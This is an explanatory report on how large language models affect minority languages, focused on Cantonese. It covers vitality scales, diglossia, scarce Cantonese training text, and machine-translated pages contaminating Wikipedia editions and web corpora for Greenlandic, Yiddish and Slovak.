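# Large language models and the survival of minority languages and dialects, with Cantonese as the main case

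## What keeps a language alive, and where does Cantonese stand?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by calculating which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people now use them to search, translate, study and draft letters. The models work best in English and a few dozen other languages with a great deal of text online. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have little online text. Specialists call these languages "low-resource", a term that refers only to the amount of data, so a low-resource language can have many millions of speakers.

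About 85 million people speak Cantonese or one of its close relatives, mainly in Hong Kong, Macau, the Chinese province of Guangdong and emigrant communities abroad, but they mostly don't use it for formal writing. Language models could give Cantonese and smaller languages new uses, or they could draw speakers further toward the big languages that the models handle best. Judging which is happening requires some measure of how well a language is doing.

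### How linguists grade a language's health

Language vitality means how securely people use a language and pass it on. It depends on factors such as law, schooling, jobs and the number of speakers. But according to *Endangered Languages*, a page from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, the scholarly consensus is that the most important factor is whether parents still pass the language on to their children.

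The most widely used measure of a language's vitality is the Expanded Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale (EGIDS), which the linguists Paul Lewis and Gary Simons published in 2010. It has thirteen levels, running from 0 (an international language such as English) to 10 (extinct), so a higher number means a weaker language. UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, has its own, shorter scale. Five of the EGIDS levels illustrate how the two scales correspond.

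| EGIDS level | Who uses the language, and where | UNESCO degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2, Provincial | People use it in schools, work, mass media and government across a major region | Safe |
| 6a, Vigorous | All generations speak it face to face, and the situation is sustainable | Safe |
| 6b, Threatened | All generations still speak it, but it is losing users | Vulnerable |
| 7, Shifting | Parents can speak it among themselves but do not pass it on to their children | Definitely endangered |
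| 8a, Moribund | The only active speakers are grandparents or older | Severely endangered |

The step from 6b to 7 happens inside the home and can take a single generation. UNESCO's *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003), the expert group's document behind the agency's scale, describes families at this stage in which parents may still address their children in the old language, but the children typically answer in another.

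Transmission is the first of nine factors in that document. The others include the number of speakers, their share of the population, the settings in which they use the language, its uptake in new media, teaching materials, government policy and the community's own attitudes. The experts warn against adding up the grades or relying on any one of them. Even a "safe" grade for transmission doesn't guarantee a language's future, because parents can stop passing it on at any time.

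Global figures for language loss deserve some caution. UNESCO's experts estimated in 2003 that dominant languages might replace about 90% of all languages by the end of this century. A more popular claim is that one language dies every two weeks. *What do we know about the language extinction rate?* traces this claim to a 2000 book by the linguist David Crystal. Crystal based the rate on earlier work by Michael Krauss, not on a count of language deaths. Krauss had projected that 3,000 languages could die out during the twenty-first century, and Crystal spread that loss evenly over the hundred years to illustrate it.

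### Digital language death

People who want to "save" a language may want to record it, give it a digital presence, or have children speak it. Achieving one of these aims does not achieve the others. Recording produces grammars, dictionaries and annotated audio. UNESCO grades this material separately, as a guide to how urgently linguists need to start work. A language can have a good published grammar and no living speakers. Digital presence is the extent to which people use a language online and software supports it, from keyboards and spellcheckers to language models, and it can grow while the language's vitality falls.

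The Hungarian computational linguist András Kornai (2013) gave the first systematic statement of the worry about computers and small languages in *Digital Language Death*. He began with three signs that linguists had long used to recognise a dying language: other languages take over whole areas of life, such as commerce; the young lose respect for the language; and finally, some speakers understand their elders but command only a simplified grammar. Kornai argued that each sign now has a digital counterpart. If people text, shop and deal with officials in another language, their own has lost those functions, even if they still speak it at dinner. Young people may speak it fluently and still think it unsuitable for a screen.

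Norwegian provided the clearest case because its two official written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, are used in the same rich, well-connected country. Bokmål users outnumbered Nynorsk users by about seven to one, but when Kornai's team crawled Norwegian websites, they found 1,620 million words of Bokmål and 26 million of Nynorsk, a ratio of more than sixty to one. Much of the Nynorsk came from public bodies that publish in both standards. Mandinka is spoken in West Africa, at the other end of the wealth scale, by 1.35 million people who think well of it. EGIDS puts it at level 5, comfortably alive, but fewer than 1% of its speakers could read and write it, and the trial version of a Mandinka Wikipedia had attracted no native speakers.

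To see how common this was, Kornai assembled data on more than 8,000 languages and sorted them into four classes. "Thriving" and "vital" languages had active online use. "Heritage" languages, such as Latin or Classical Chinese, had texts online but no native speakers conversing there. "Still" languages had no detectable online presence. Kornai trained statistical classifiers on clear examples of each class and applied them to the remaining languages, using indicators such as the EGIDS level, the number of speakers, the quality of the Wikipedia edition and the existence of a spellchecker. About 170 languages, or 2%, were classified as having moved into digital use or being in the process of doing so. Another 140 were borderline. More than 96% were classified as digitally dead, and Kornai held that no policy could now do much to change that.

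Kornai's description of languages in 2013 is more persuasive than the forecast. Kornai drew the "still" examples from languages with no Wikipedia, spellchecker or software support, then classified other languages partly by the same indicators. The high accuracy of the classifiers (95 to 100% on the living-or-dead question) therefore mostly shows that the two groups looked very different at the time. It does not show that a language cannot move from one group to the other. The study also measured written text and left out mobile phones for lack of data, which is a large omission for languages that people mainly speak.

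Two of its findings have lasted better. The best predictor of a language's digital status was its ordinary vitality, so the two tend to match, though not always. The number of archived texts predicted almost nothing. That is a correlation, and archives may do good in other ways, but it is a reason not to treat a collection of recordings as a sign of living use. Kornai also noticed how easily people can inflate a digital presence. The Wikipedia in Volapük, an invented language, ranked 37th by number of articles, but nearly all of them were machine-generated entries about places. Once Kornai discounted such stubs, it ranked 163rd.

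### Why Cantonese is both a "language" and a "dialect"

To use scales like these, someone must first decide what counts as a language. Cantonese belongs to Yue, one of seven major groups of Chinese. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) describes it as not mutually intelligible with Putonghua, the standard Mandarin of mainland China, so a speaker of one cannot understand the other without learning it. By that test they are different languages. But Chinese officials and many Cantonese speakers call Cantonese a dialect, or *fangyan* ("regional speech"), because its speakers share a state, a script and a literary tradition with Mandarin speakers. By contrast, Norwegian, Swedish and Danish count as separate languages because each has its own country, even though their speakers can largely understand one another.

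The label is therefore partly political, and it has consequences for software. Kornai points out that Wikipedia considers only languages with their own code in an international register. Yue has one, and there is a Cantonese Wikipedia. But Kornai's list of sixteen thriving languages has a single entry for "Chinese", in traditional and simplified characters, and either script can be used to write Mandarin or Cantonese. A survey built this way can find superb support for Chinese without measuring support for Cantonese.

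### Speaking one way and writing another

Cantonese speakers live with diglossia, in which a community uses one language variety for formal purposes and another for everyday ones. UNESCO's experts associate diglossia with a dominant language used in offices and schools and a weaker one used at home. Hong Kong differs somewhat because people there also speak Cantonese in formal settings, so the division is mainly between speech and writing. Children grow up speaking Cantonese and then learn at school to write standard written Chinese, whose grammar and vocabulary come from Mandarin. They read it aloud with Cantonese pronunciations, but they would not speak that way in conversation.

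"He is eating at home now" is 佢而家喺屋企食緊飯 in written Cantonese, which follows speech, and 他現在正在家裏吃飯 in standard written Chinese.

| Meaning | Written Cantonese | Standard written Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| he (佢 also means "she") | 佢 | 他 |
| now | 而家 | 現在 |
| at | 喺 | 在 |
| home | 屋企 | 家裏 |
| eat | 食 | 吃 |
| action in progress | 緊, after the verb | 正, before 在 |
| meal (literally "cooked rice") | 飯 | 飯 |

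Both versions have nine characters, but they share only the last word. The character 家 appears in both, but it is half of the word for "now" in the Cantonese sentence and means "home" in the standard one. The grammar also differs. Cantonese marks an action in progress with a particle after the verb, while the standard sentence puts its marker before the verb.

Written Cantonese is common in text messages, online forums, advertisements and comics. School essays, contracts and most news reports use standard written Chinese, so a Cantonese speaker may write all day and use hardly any Cantonese.

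### The position in Hong Kong and Guangzhou

Cantonese is strong as a spoken language in Hong Kong. The 2021 census found that 6,328,947 residents aged five and over, or 88.2% of that age group, used it as their usual language. The number had grown from 6,264,700 in 2016, though the share had fallen slightly from 88.9%. CUHK puts the share at 93.7% in 2021, down from 94.6%, when people who speak it as an additional language are included. These are the latest complete figures because the next census runs until 31 December 2026, according to the government's *2026 census begins in Jan* (2025).

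Cantonese also has the institutional backing that most endangered languages lack. Hong Kong's Basic Law, its constitutional document, makes Chinese and English official without specifying a spoken form of Chinese, but in practice that form is Cantonese. STRiDE's *Key languages, ethnic groups and minority groups* (2022), a country profile from a dementia-research project, notes that Cantonese is widely used in education, broadcasting, government, the legislature and the courts. That matches the EGIDS description of a level 2 (provincial) language. Chaak-ming Lau, a linguist at the Education University of Hong Kong, considers Cantonese very far from endangered.

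The share of Hong Kong people who can speak Mandarin rose from a quarter in 1996 to more than half in 2021, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022). Very few use it as their main language: about 1% before the 1997 handover and roughly double that 25 years later. Migration adds to the pressure on Cantonese. Radio Free Asia's *Falling Numbers of Cantonese Speakers in Hong Kong Spark Fears For The Future*, a report on the 2016 census, says that the roughly 166,000 people who had moved from the mainland in the previous seven years were better educated than earlier arrivals and less likely to speak Cantonese. None of this amounts to language loss, and UNESCO's experts stress that multilingualism alone is not necessarily a threat.

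The headline census figure of 88.2%, however, is a poor guide to whether parents are passing Cantonese on to their children, which matters most. It covers everyone aged five and over, so it would barely change for years even if many families with young children switched to Putonghua or English at home tomorrow. Judging the future of Cantonese with confidence would require tracking the home language of the youngest children over time.

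The argument now centres on schools. Official policy aims at "two written and three spoken languages", meaning written Chinese and English, and spoken Cantonese, Putonghua and English. All primary pupils study Putonghua. Some schools also use it to teach the Chinese-language subject, which divides opinion. The Standard's *Public split over putonghua for civil servants, students* describes a survey by New Youth Forum, a group that wanted each school to choose its language for those lessons according to its teachers' qualifications and its pupils' command of the language.

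A new dispute in late 2026 concerns how children learn to type Chinese. The Education Bureau's draft curriculum for a new technology subject would introduce seven-year-olds to typing with pinyin, the Roman spelling of Putonghua. Schools would begin teaching the subject in 2028/29. In *倡小學二年級學拼音（Pinyin）輸入法*, an article for the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, 森焱 (2026) observed that the draft does not mention Cangjie or Quick, the established methods in which a typist builds characters from their component shapes.

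Lau supports early typing lessons but wants children to try several methods, including Jyutping, a Roman spelling of Cantonese. *教育局擬小二教漢語拼音輸入法 學者倡兼教粵拼* (森焱, 2026) reports Lau's example of 深, "deep", which ends in *n* in Putonghua and *m* in Cantonese. Lau fears that children who learn only the pinyin spelling may stop closing their lips at the end of the Cantonese word. Pinyin is also poorly suited to typing local vocabulary and characters in Hong Kong place names, such as the 鰂 of 鰂魚涌 (Quarry Bay). To type 喺 by pinyin, a child must know a Putonghua reading for a word that Putonghua speakers do not use.

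Defenders of the plan see it as practical. The Education Bureau replied that pinyin can lighten pupils' load, according to *小二學拼音輸入法惹議* (2026) in the newspaper Wen Wei Po (香港文匯報). In the same paper's *能說便能打 拼音寫我心* (2026), a primary-school head argues that shape-based typing forces small children to memorise a whole new code, whereas they already learn pinyin in Putonghua class, and that the draft sets aside only about three lessons for it. Tang Fei, who represents the education sector in the legislature, adds that pinyin will help pupils communicate with Chinese users elsewhere.

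Three lessons are unlikely to change what any family speaks at home, but they are more likely to affect writing. Children who can type only through Putonghua will find standard Chinese easy to produce and Cantonese awkward. This creates a small standardisation pressure, meaning a push from people's own variety toward a dominant one. Lau's fear about pronunciation is plausible, but so far it is a linguist's prediction rather than a measured result.

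Cantonese is weaker in Guangzhou, the mainland city once known in English as Canton. National law promotes Putonghua, schools teach in it, and about half of the city's nearly 19 million residents in 2020 were migrants, many from places where people do not speak Cantonese. In 2010, a proposal to move more of the city's television programmes into Putonghua drew street protests. Residents have complained for years that children understand their grandparents' Cantonese but answer in Putonghua. If this is common, it matches what UNESCO calls "dwindling domains", in which the dominant language enters the home. It is hard to know how common it is, because China's census does not ask what people speak at home. A single grade for Cantonese would hide the difference between the two cities.

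### How a language model is made

Developers start building a language model by assembling a corpus, a large collection of text, much of it usually from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software splits the text into tokens, which may be words, single characters or fragments of characters. In pre-training, the model assigns a probability, at each point in the corpus, to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with good answers. Many recent models also write out a reasoning trace, a passage of working, before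 the final answer. The trace is ordinary generated text and may be in a different language from the question.

A model learns Cantonese from the examples in its training text, not from grammar rules that someone enters, and the mix of languages in that text affects which words it is likely to produce. Suppose the text contains a thousand sentences with the standard word 在 ("at") for every one with the Cantonese 喺. A question in Cantonese will make 喺 more likely, because the word usually appears with other Cantonese words, but the model has had far fewer examples from which to learn when to use it and what should follow. Diglossia makes the imbalance worse than the number of speakers would suggest, because much of what Cantonese speakers have published is in standard written Chinese. A model can learn their news, their opinions and their knowledge of Hong Kong from text that isn't in the language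 they speak.

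## Why is there so little Cantonese text to train on?

Turkish and Cantonese each have roughly 85 million native speakers, but the web has far more text in Turkish. In *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of web text in well over a thousand languages, Turkish is the fifteenth largest, with 95 million documents and 285 gigabytes of text. Cantonese is not among the collection's 80 largest languages. The 80th, Central Kurdish, has 2.4 gigabytes, so the collection has at least a hundred times as much Turkish as Cantonese. Even Icelandic, with fewer than half a million speakers, has 10 gigabytes.

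Some of the gap may come from mislabelling, because the software that sorted the pages could have filed Cantonese under Mandarin. But Arabic, which also has diglossia, shows a similar gap. The same collection has 294 gigabytes of Standard Arabic and only 2.9 gigabytes of Egyptian Arabic, which tens of millions of people speak every day. This suggests that much of the gap comes from how people write.

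### Why people seldom write Cantonese

*CantoNLU* (Min, Ng and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests of how well models understand Cantonese, attributes the shortage of data to policy and diglossia. The shortage is worst in the kinds of text that developers most want, such as news. Some Cantonese writing is in private messages, which a public web archive can't collect.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026), a report on two models that can reason in Cantonese, also points to a long-standing view of written Cantonese as informal or vulgar. People who hold that view will switch to standard written Chinese for anything important, even where no rule requires it. Written Cantonese has spread anyway, and the Hong Kong University Press book that contains *Spoken and Written Cantonese* has a chapter on its spread. According to that book, a spoken vernacular becomes a written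 language partly by taking on more social functions. Cantonese has done this in entertainment and advertising, but much less in scholarship or law.

Schools don't teach written Cantonese, so no authority sets its spelling. The word for "give" may appear as 畀, 俾 or 比, which also means "compare", so a model has fewer examples of each spelling to learn from. Writers also mix in English words. Most use the traditional characters of Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, but some use the simplified characters of mainland China.

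Early software also made Cantonese harder to type. *Developing and Utilizing a Large-Scale Cantonese Dataset for Multi-Tasking* (Jiang, Truong and colleagues, 2025) lists the variety of character encodings and input methods among the obstacles. Big5, the encoding that most Traditional Chinese software used in the 1990s, came from Taiwan and had no code for several everyday Cantonese characters. People typed "o係" for 喺, using the Latin letter for the small box on the left. Modern devices support 喺, but old pages still contain the workaround.

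A great deal of Cantonese exists only as sound. Hong Kong has produced decades of Cantonese films, television and radio, but Jiang and colleagues found that subtitlers often put the dialogue into formal Chinese, which is more concise and easier to type and read. Transcripts of public radio programmes and of the legislature's debates are more faithful, but the team could find no large collection open to them. Linguists' transcripts are accurate but small. One corpus of old Hong Kong films has a million tokens, and one of radio programmes and phone-ins has 170,000. *WenetSpeech-Yue*, which presents a large new corpus of Cantonese speech, attributes the lag in Cantonese speech recognition and synthesis to a shortage of well-annotated recordings.

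Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes. Schooling probably matters most, because it affects the others. If schools taught children to write Cantonese, the language would gain agreed spellings and lose some of its stigma, and publishers would have readers for serious books in it.

### Telling Cantonese from standard written Chinese

To collect existing Cantonese text, developers need software that can pick it out from other Chinese pages. The script doesn't help much, because Cantonese and standard written Chinese both use Chinese characters, so a detector looks for words that only one of them uses. In the earlier example about eating at home, 佢, 而家 and 喺 point to Cantonese, while 他, 現在 and 在 point to standard written Chinese. A text with both kinds of marker, such as a standard news report that quotes a witness in Cantonese, counts as mixed. Sentences with no markers,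 such as 我愛香港 ("I love Hong Kong"), which is correct in either variety, are labelled neutral. The detector must also ignore accidental matches. In Cantonese 係 means "is", but it is also half of 關係, the standard word for "relationship".

Chaak-ming Lau, the linguist who wants schools to teach Jyutping typing, published a method of this kind with two colleagues in 2024. He also co-wrote *CantoneseLLM v2*, whose team used CantoneseDetect, a program built on that method. According to its documentation, a related program, CanCLID's *canto-filter*, misses some Cantonese sentences because its developers wanted clean training data and set strict rules to keep Mandarin out. The program also relies on writers using the recommended characters. It labels 畀本書我 ("give me the book") as Cantonese, but changes the label to neutral if the writer uses 比 for "give".

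A person would still recognise the second version as Cantonese from its word order. Min and colleagues give a similar example, in which Cantonese speakers say "give money you" and Mandarin speakers say "give you money". A program that checks only words misses this difference, so inconsistent spelling makes Cantonese text look even scarcer than it is. The problem is worst for short posts, because a long page will usually contain some other marker of Cantonese. Text in simplified characters must be converted before the program can judge it, and a user who skipped this step would lose much of what people in Guangzhou write.

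### Thirteen years of web pages

Cheng and colleagues wanted text for continued pre-training, which means training an existing model further on raw text. They downloaded all 111 snapshots that Common Crawl had published between 2013 and September 2025. They selected the Chinese pages, then discarded any in which simplified characters made up more than 1% of the text, along with repetitive pages and near-duplicates. They used CantoneseDetect to find the Cantonese documents in what was left, and after removing duplicates again across all the years, they had 477,298. This total excludes Wikipedia and LIHKG, a popular Hong Kong forum, because the team could get both more reliably elsewhere.

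A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then rated each document from 1 to 5 for educational quality and estimated how quickly its information would go out of date. The team kept every document rated 5, those rated 4 if they contained lasting information, and those rated 3 if they were timeless and written for a more advanced audience than the general public. This left only 31,505 documents. The team put standard written Chinese through a similar process, but searched only eight snapshots from 2025.

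| Stage | Cantonese | Standard written Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots searched | 111 (2013–2025) | 8 (2025) |
| Documents before quality scoring | 477,298 | 2,500,553, after a keyword search |
| Documents after quality scoring | 31,505 (6.6%) | 769,060 (30.8%) |
| Documents after a second scoring and a regional check | no such step | 141,230 |
| Tokens in the final corpus | 42.4 million | 215.4 million |

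The 6.6% and 30.8% figures are not exactly comparable. A different model scored the standard Chinese pages, which had already passed a search for 345 keywords, including school science terms and academic phrases. Still, diglossia would produce a gap like this, because a filter that looks for lasting, educational writing will reject most of what people write in a language they use for chatting.

Only roughly 33 million of the final 42.4 million tokens came from the web. A model wrote the rest, about 23%. The typical surviving document was short, at 995 characters, so the team had the model write questions and answers about each one.

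These 42.4 million tokens are 5.4% of the team's corpus of 784 million. The total share of Cantonese is higher, because the corpus also contains forum posts and web fiction from other sources. It would be 25% if all of those were in Cantonese. Standard written Chinese from Common Crawl is the largest single part, at 27.5%. English, included to keep the models from losing general knowledge, makes up 20.9%.

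Teams working on languages with more available text have used far more of it for the same kind of training. Cheng and colleagues cite 35.1 billion tokens for Taiwan-LLM, a model adapted to Taiwanese Mandarin, and 200 billion for Swallow, a Japanese project. Those corpora are about 45 and 255 times the size of the Cantonese team's. Taiwan-LLM had about 1,500 tokens for each of Taiwan's roughly 23 million people. CantoneseLLM v2 had nine for each Cantonese speaker, or only half a token counting just the Cantonese from Common Crawl. Models split text differently, so all these comparisons are approximate.

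Part of the difference comes from the team's computing budget, which kept it from adding much more standard written Chinese. It had no such surplus of Cantonese. Even if it had skipped its strict quality filter and kept all 477,298 documents, it would have had about 500 million tokens of Cantonese, assuming the rejected documents were about as long as the rest. That is only a seventieth of Taiwan-LLM's corpus.

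Long Cantonese texts are also scarce. Cheng and colleagues found that web fiction was the only source in which Cantonese continued for tens of thousands of tokens. They collected 6,819 works, which average nearly 20,000 tokens each and make up 17.1% of the corpus. A model can therefore learn how a Cantonese novel keeps a story going, but it will have few long reports, lectures or legal arguments to learn from, since hardly anyone has written them in Cantonese. The team had so little Cantonese news that it paid for a model to write commentary on clusters of articles.

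The amount of Taiwanese text on the web also makes it harder to build a model for Hong Kong. Selecting pages in Traditional characters removes most mainland text but leaves a great deal of Taiwanese Mandarin. In the 2025 pages that had passed the keyword search, 49.1% of the text centred on Taiwan and 14.8% on Hong Kong. The imbalance is probably greater across the whole Traditional Chinese web, because many of the search keywords referred to Hong Kong culture and policy. Without a regional check, a developer who selected "Traditional Chinese" text would train a model on more material about Taiwan than about Hong Kong, and on little Cantonese.

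### A larger corpus with looser rules

Jiang and colleagues had reached a much bigger total a year earlier with YueData, a corpus they describe as having over 2 billion tokens. About 1.37 billion of these are raw text for continued pre-training, and the other 1.29 billion are fine-tuning examples, many of which a model translated from standard Chinese.

| Source of YueData's raw text | Tokens (millions) |
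|---|---|
| Existing collections on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models | 403 |
| OpenRice restaurant reviews | 350 |
| LIHKG forum threads | 320 |
| Common Crawl | 270 |
| *Apple Daily*, a defunct Hong Kong newspaper | 23 |
| Cantonese Wikipedia | 7 |

The Common Crawl portion alone is more than six times what Cheng and colleagues kept. Much of the difference must come from the rules for which text to include. Jiang's team used a general language identifier and accepted pages labelled either Cantonese or Traditional Chinese. The second label also fits standard written Chinese from Hong Kong or Taiwan. Min and colleagues confirm that corpora such as YueData often contain substantial amounts of text that isn't Cantonese. They give no percentage, so the amount of real Cantonese in YueData remains unknown.

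Nearly half of the raw text is forum threads and restaurant reviews. These are good sources of colloquial Cantonese, and Cheng's quality filter would have removed most of them. But they are narrow in subject and often very short. One set of 30 million sentences averages 22 characters per entry, and half the posts in the newer LIHKG collection have 13 characters or fewer. Jiang's team also cut off any sequence at 1,000 characters, so a model can learn little from YueData about sustaining Cantonese over a long passage.

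The looser rules gave a model more slang and everyday grammar but let in an unknown amount of standard Chinese, while the stricter rules gave it cleaner text and more facts. Even if every raw token in YueData were Cantonese, Taiwan-LLM's corpus would still be about 26 times as large. Both Cantonese corpora also draw heavily on Hong Kong sources. Jiang and colleagues warn that their model may favour Hong Kong idioms, which could limit its usefulness to speakers elsewhere.

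Some sources of Cantonese text remain unused. Jiang's team did not collect text from HK01, a news portal that it considered rich in Cantonese, or from several other large forums. Better access to broadcast and legislative transcripts would also supply the formal speech that forums lack. These sources could multiply the amount of usable Cantonese, but they seem unlikely to close a gap of this size.

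### Cantonese among the world's languages

In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (2020), Pratik Joshi and colleagues sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by how much raw text and how many labelled datasets each had. Seven languages were in the top class. About 88% had almost no data of either kind and were in the bottom class, which the team called "the left-behinds".

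OpenBMB's more recent *DCAD-2000* (2025) combines newly collected Common Crawl pages with existing collections. It covers 2,282 languages and classes 13 as "high" resource, 142 as "medium", 124 as "low" and 2,003 as "very low". The last group is again 88% of the total, but the match means little because the two teams used different criteria. An earlier web corpus, built from a 2020 crawl, covered 101 languages, of which 6 were "very low". Developers have since added more than two thousand languages, but they have found very little text for most of these.

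English still dominates Common Crawl, where it was the main language of 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). Turkish had 1.3% and Arabic 0.7%, although Arabic has several times as many speakers. Common Crawl labels Cantonese pages as Chinese, so there is no separate figure for Cantonese. The relative amounts of text in different languages can also be very stable. *FineWeb2* has about 61 words of Norwegian Bokmål for each word of Nynorsk, almost exactly the ratio Kornai's team found in 2013.

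Some of this scarcity is only apparent, however, because catalogues miss datasets that exist. Tan and Duan (2026), in *Beyond Catalogue Counts*, looked up the 200 most widely spoken languages in two major catalogues of language datasets. They found no entries for 118 languages and very few for another 23. They then searched research papers for datasets in these 141 languages and found 609, covering 53 of the languages. Of these datasets, 356 had working public links. Researchers had made the data, but nobody had listed it where others would look, and much of it had since become inaccessible. Labels can also hide Cantonese data. Tan and Duan counted every catalogue entry marked "Chinese" as Mandarin, a sensible rule that would nonetheless miscount any Cantonese dataset filed under that name.

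## Is machine-written text spoiling the online record of small languages?

Speakers did not write all the text that web collections file under a small language. Some of it is machine-written, meaning that a translation program or a language model produced it, whether or not a person checked it. Developers sometimes add such text to a corpus on purpose, as Cheng and colleagues did for Cantonese. The worry here is about text that gets in unnoticed and then feeds on itself:

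1. Someone who doesn't speak a language puts an English article through a translation program and publishes the result.
2. A web crawler copies the page, and sorting software files it as text in that language.
3. Developers train the next translation program or language model on the collection, errors included.
4. People use the new system to publish more pages, and the crawler returns.

Human writing in English or Turkish would far outweigh a few thousand bad pages. But Wikipedia is often one of the few public sources of text in a small language, so a single enthusiastic outsider can write much of what a model is trained on.

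### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

About 57,000 people speak Greenlandic. It is an official language, people of all ages speak it as their first language, and teenagers text in it, but its Wikipedia still failed. According to Jacob Judah's September 2025 report for MIT Technology Review, *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, people who did not speak Greenlandic had produced nearly all of the edition's 1,500 or so articles, often by pasting in the output of translation programs. One article gave Canada a population of 41. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned the language, became the edition's administrator and began by deleting almost everything. He later asked for the edition to be closed.

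Wikimedia's Language Committee agreed on 12 September 2025 to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Its decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, records that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades and that most articles were short or unintelligible. The unintelligible text came at first from experimental Greenlandic translators and more recently from tools such as Google Translate, and one administrator was left to find and delete it. The committee also mentioned an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland. It moved the remaining content to Wikimedia's Incubator, where a community could restart the edition.

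The case is good evidence for the first step of the loop but only weak evidence for the rest. The early machine translators were bad because they were experimental, and nobody has shown that their errors came from Wikipedia text. The closure also does not mean that Greenlandic is dying, since the language was doing well in homes and on phones while its Wikipedia filled with gibberish.

### Who checks the articles

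Judah gave rough figures for other editions. The magazine estimated from its own audit that more than two-thirds of pages longer than a few sentences in Inuktitut, a relative of Greenlandic spoken in Canada, contained machine-translated portions. Volunteers on the Wikipedias of four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of articles were uncorrected machine translations. The African figures are editors' impressions, and the Inuktitut figure includes pages that were only partly machine-translated.

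Edit histories give a firmer number for Swahili. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), a comparison of Wikipedia's language editions, flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%) as the work of bots or Wikipedia's translation tool, compared with 13.3% of all 889 articles checked. The flag identifies how an article began but doesn't measure its quality, since an editor may have carefully corrected a translation before publishing it.

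Machine-written text on Wikipedia predates large language models. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) reports that the first Wikipedia bot was built to write articles from US census results. Automatically generated articles make up more than half of the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and a single user generated over a million articles in Egyptian Arabic.

In 2020 a Reddit user noticed that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written more than 20,000 of the Scots Wikipedia's articles without a bot, largely in English with Scots-looking spellings and words taken from a dictionary. The teenager had started at 12 and meant well. With a language model, a volunteer can now produce in an afternoon what took him months, and the result may look more convincing.

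Inari Saami has only a few hundred speakers, in northern Finland, but its Wikipedia is sound. Judah found that fluent speakers check the articles and care more about quality than the number of pages. Local teachers ask for articles on subjects they want to cover.

Large Wikipedia editions have a different protection in their many critical readers. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes a non-profit that paid contractors to translate articles with language models. An editor looked up a book cited in a draft about a French noble family and found that the cited page did not mention the family. After finding more errors like this, editors agreed to block any of these translators who received four warnings in six months and then failed another check. The Greenlandic edition had only one administrator to check articles and deal with errors, and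 that administrator was not a native speaker. The number of people able and willing to read the articles seems to matter more than the number of speakers or the technology used.

Online bookshops have no such editors. Judah reported that Amazon was selling apparently AI-written books for learners of Inuktitut, Cree and Manx, and that the linguist Richard Compton had reviewed an Inuktitut phrasebook and dismissed it as nonsense. Beginners are the least able to notice such errors, so these books can do harm even if no model trains on them. It is unknown how many of them exist or how many people have learned from one.

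### What the crawlers collected in Yiddish

The second step, in which crawlers gather the bad pages, is the best measured. In *MAMELOSHNLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) audited the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used pre-ChatGPT collection of web text in 101 languages. About a million people speak Yiddish, a Germanic language that is written in Hebrew letters and has many words from Hebrew and Aramaic.

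| What the "Yiddish" pages were | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text from known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% |
| Apparent machine translation | 42,765 | 29.8% |
| Hebrew labelled as Yiddish | 31,485 | 21.9% |
| Fragments, mixed pages and small unlisted sources | 8,871 | 6.2% |

The team used a purpose-built classifier to find the Hebrew and identified machine translation mainly from web addresses, looking for sites that offered a "Yiddish edition" alongside editions in many other languages. In a sample of 50 suspect sites, the average site appeared in 25 languages, while genuine Yiddish outlets rarely had even one other edition. Most of the suspect sites offered gambling, games, pornography or filler. Most native Yiddish speakers live in strictly Orthodox Jewish communities, an unlikely audience for such pages. The 29.8% is a minimum, because some of the unsorted remainder may also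 be machine translation.

A web address can be a misleading sign of machine translation. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026), an AI agent searched the Slovak part of *FineWeb2* for faults and reported a group of sites as a machine-translation farm. A native speaker who read 14 of their pages, without knowing where they came from, found one defective, about the same rate as in a random sample. The Yiddish result, however, has independent support: 10.2% of content words on the known Yiddish sites came from Hebrew or Aramaic, compared with 3.6% in the suspected translations.

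The same Slovak audit found a much bigger problem, a machine-generated content farm that accounted for 1.4 million pages, or 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. The farm was almost absent before 2022 but then grew quickly, and its pages had passed all of the collection's filters. If this can happen to a language with five million speakers and a well-kept corpus, smaller languages are unlikely to be safe.

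*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), the study usually cited for the web as a whole, examined 6.38 billion web sentences that had a match in at least one other language. Of these, 57.1% existed in three or more languages, a figure often misread as a share of the whole web. In the ten languages with the least data, the average sentence existed in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Human translators rarely put the same short sentence into eight languages, so machines probably produced most of these translations.

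### Whether models learn the errors

Katz and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B, a general open-weight model from Meta, with the same model after further training on 915 million words of checked Yiddish. Both translated 5,287 English sentences. Words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin made up 6.2% of content words in the human versions, 4.7% in the retrained model's and 1.6% in Llama's. For example, Llama often used a Germanic alternative where a Yiddish writer would use the Hebrew-derived word for "family". Readers could understand Llama's Yiddish, but it lacked much of the Hebrew and Aramaic vocabulary, and a standard automatic score of translation quality barely reflected the loss.

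The team concluded that Llama was reproducing the limited vocabulary of machine-translated web pages. That is plausible, but Llama may instead be drawing on German, since its training data contained far more German than Yiddish. The retraining also changed both the quantity and the quality of the Yiddish text, so the improvement can't be attributed to the absence of bad pages alone.

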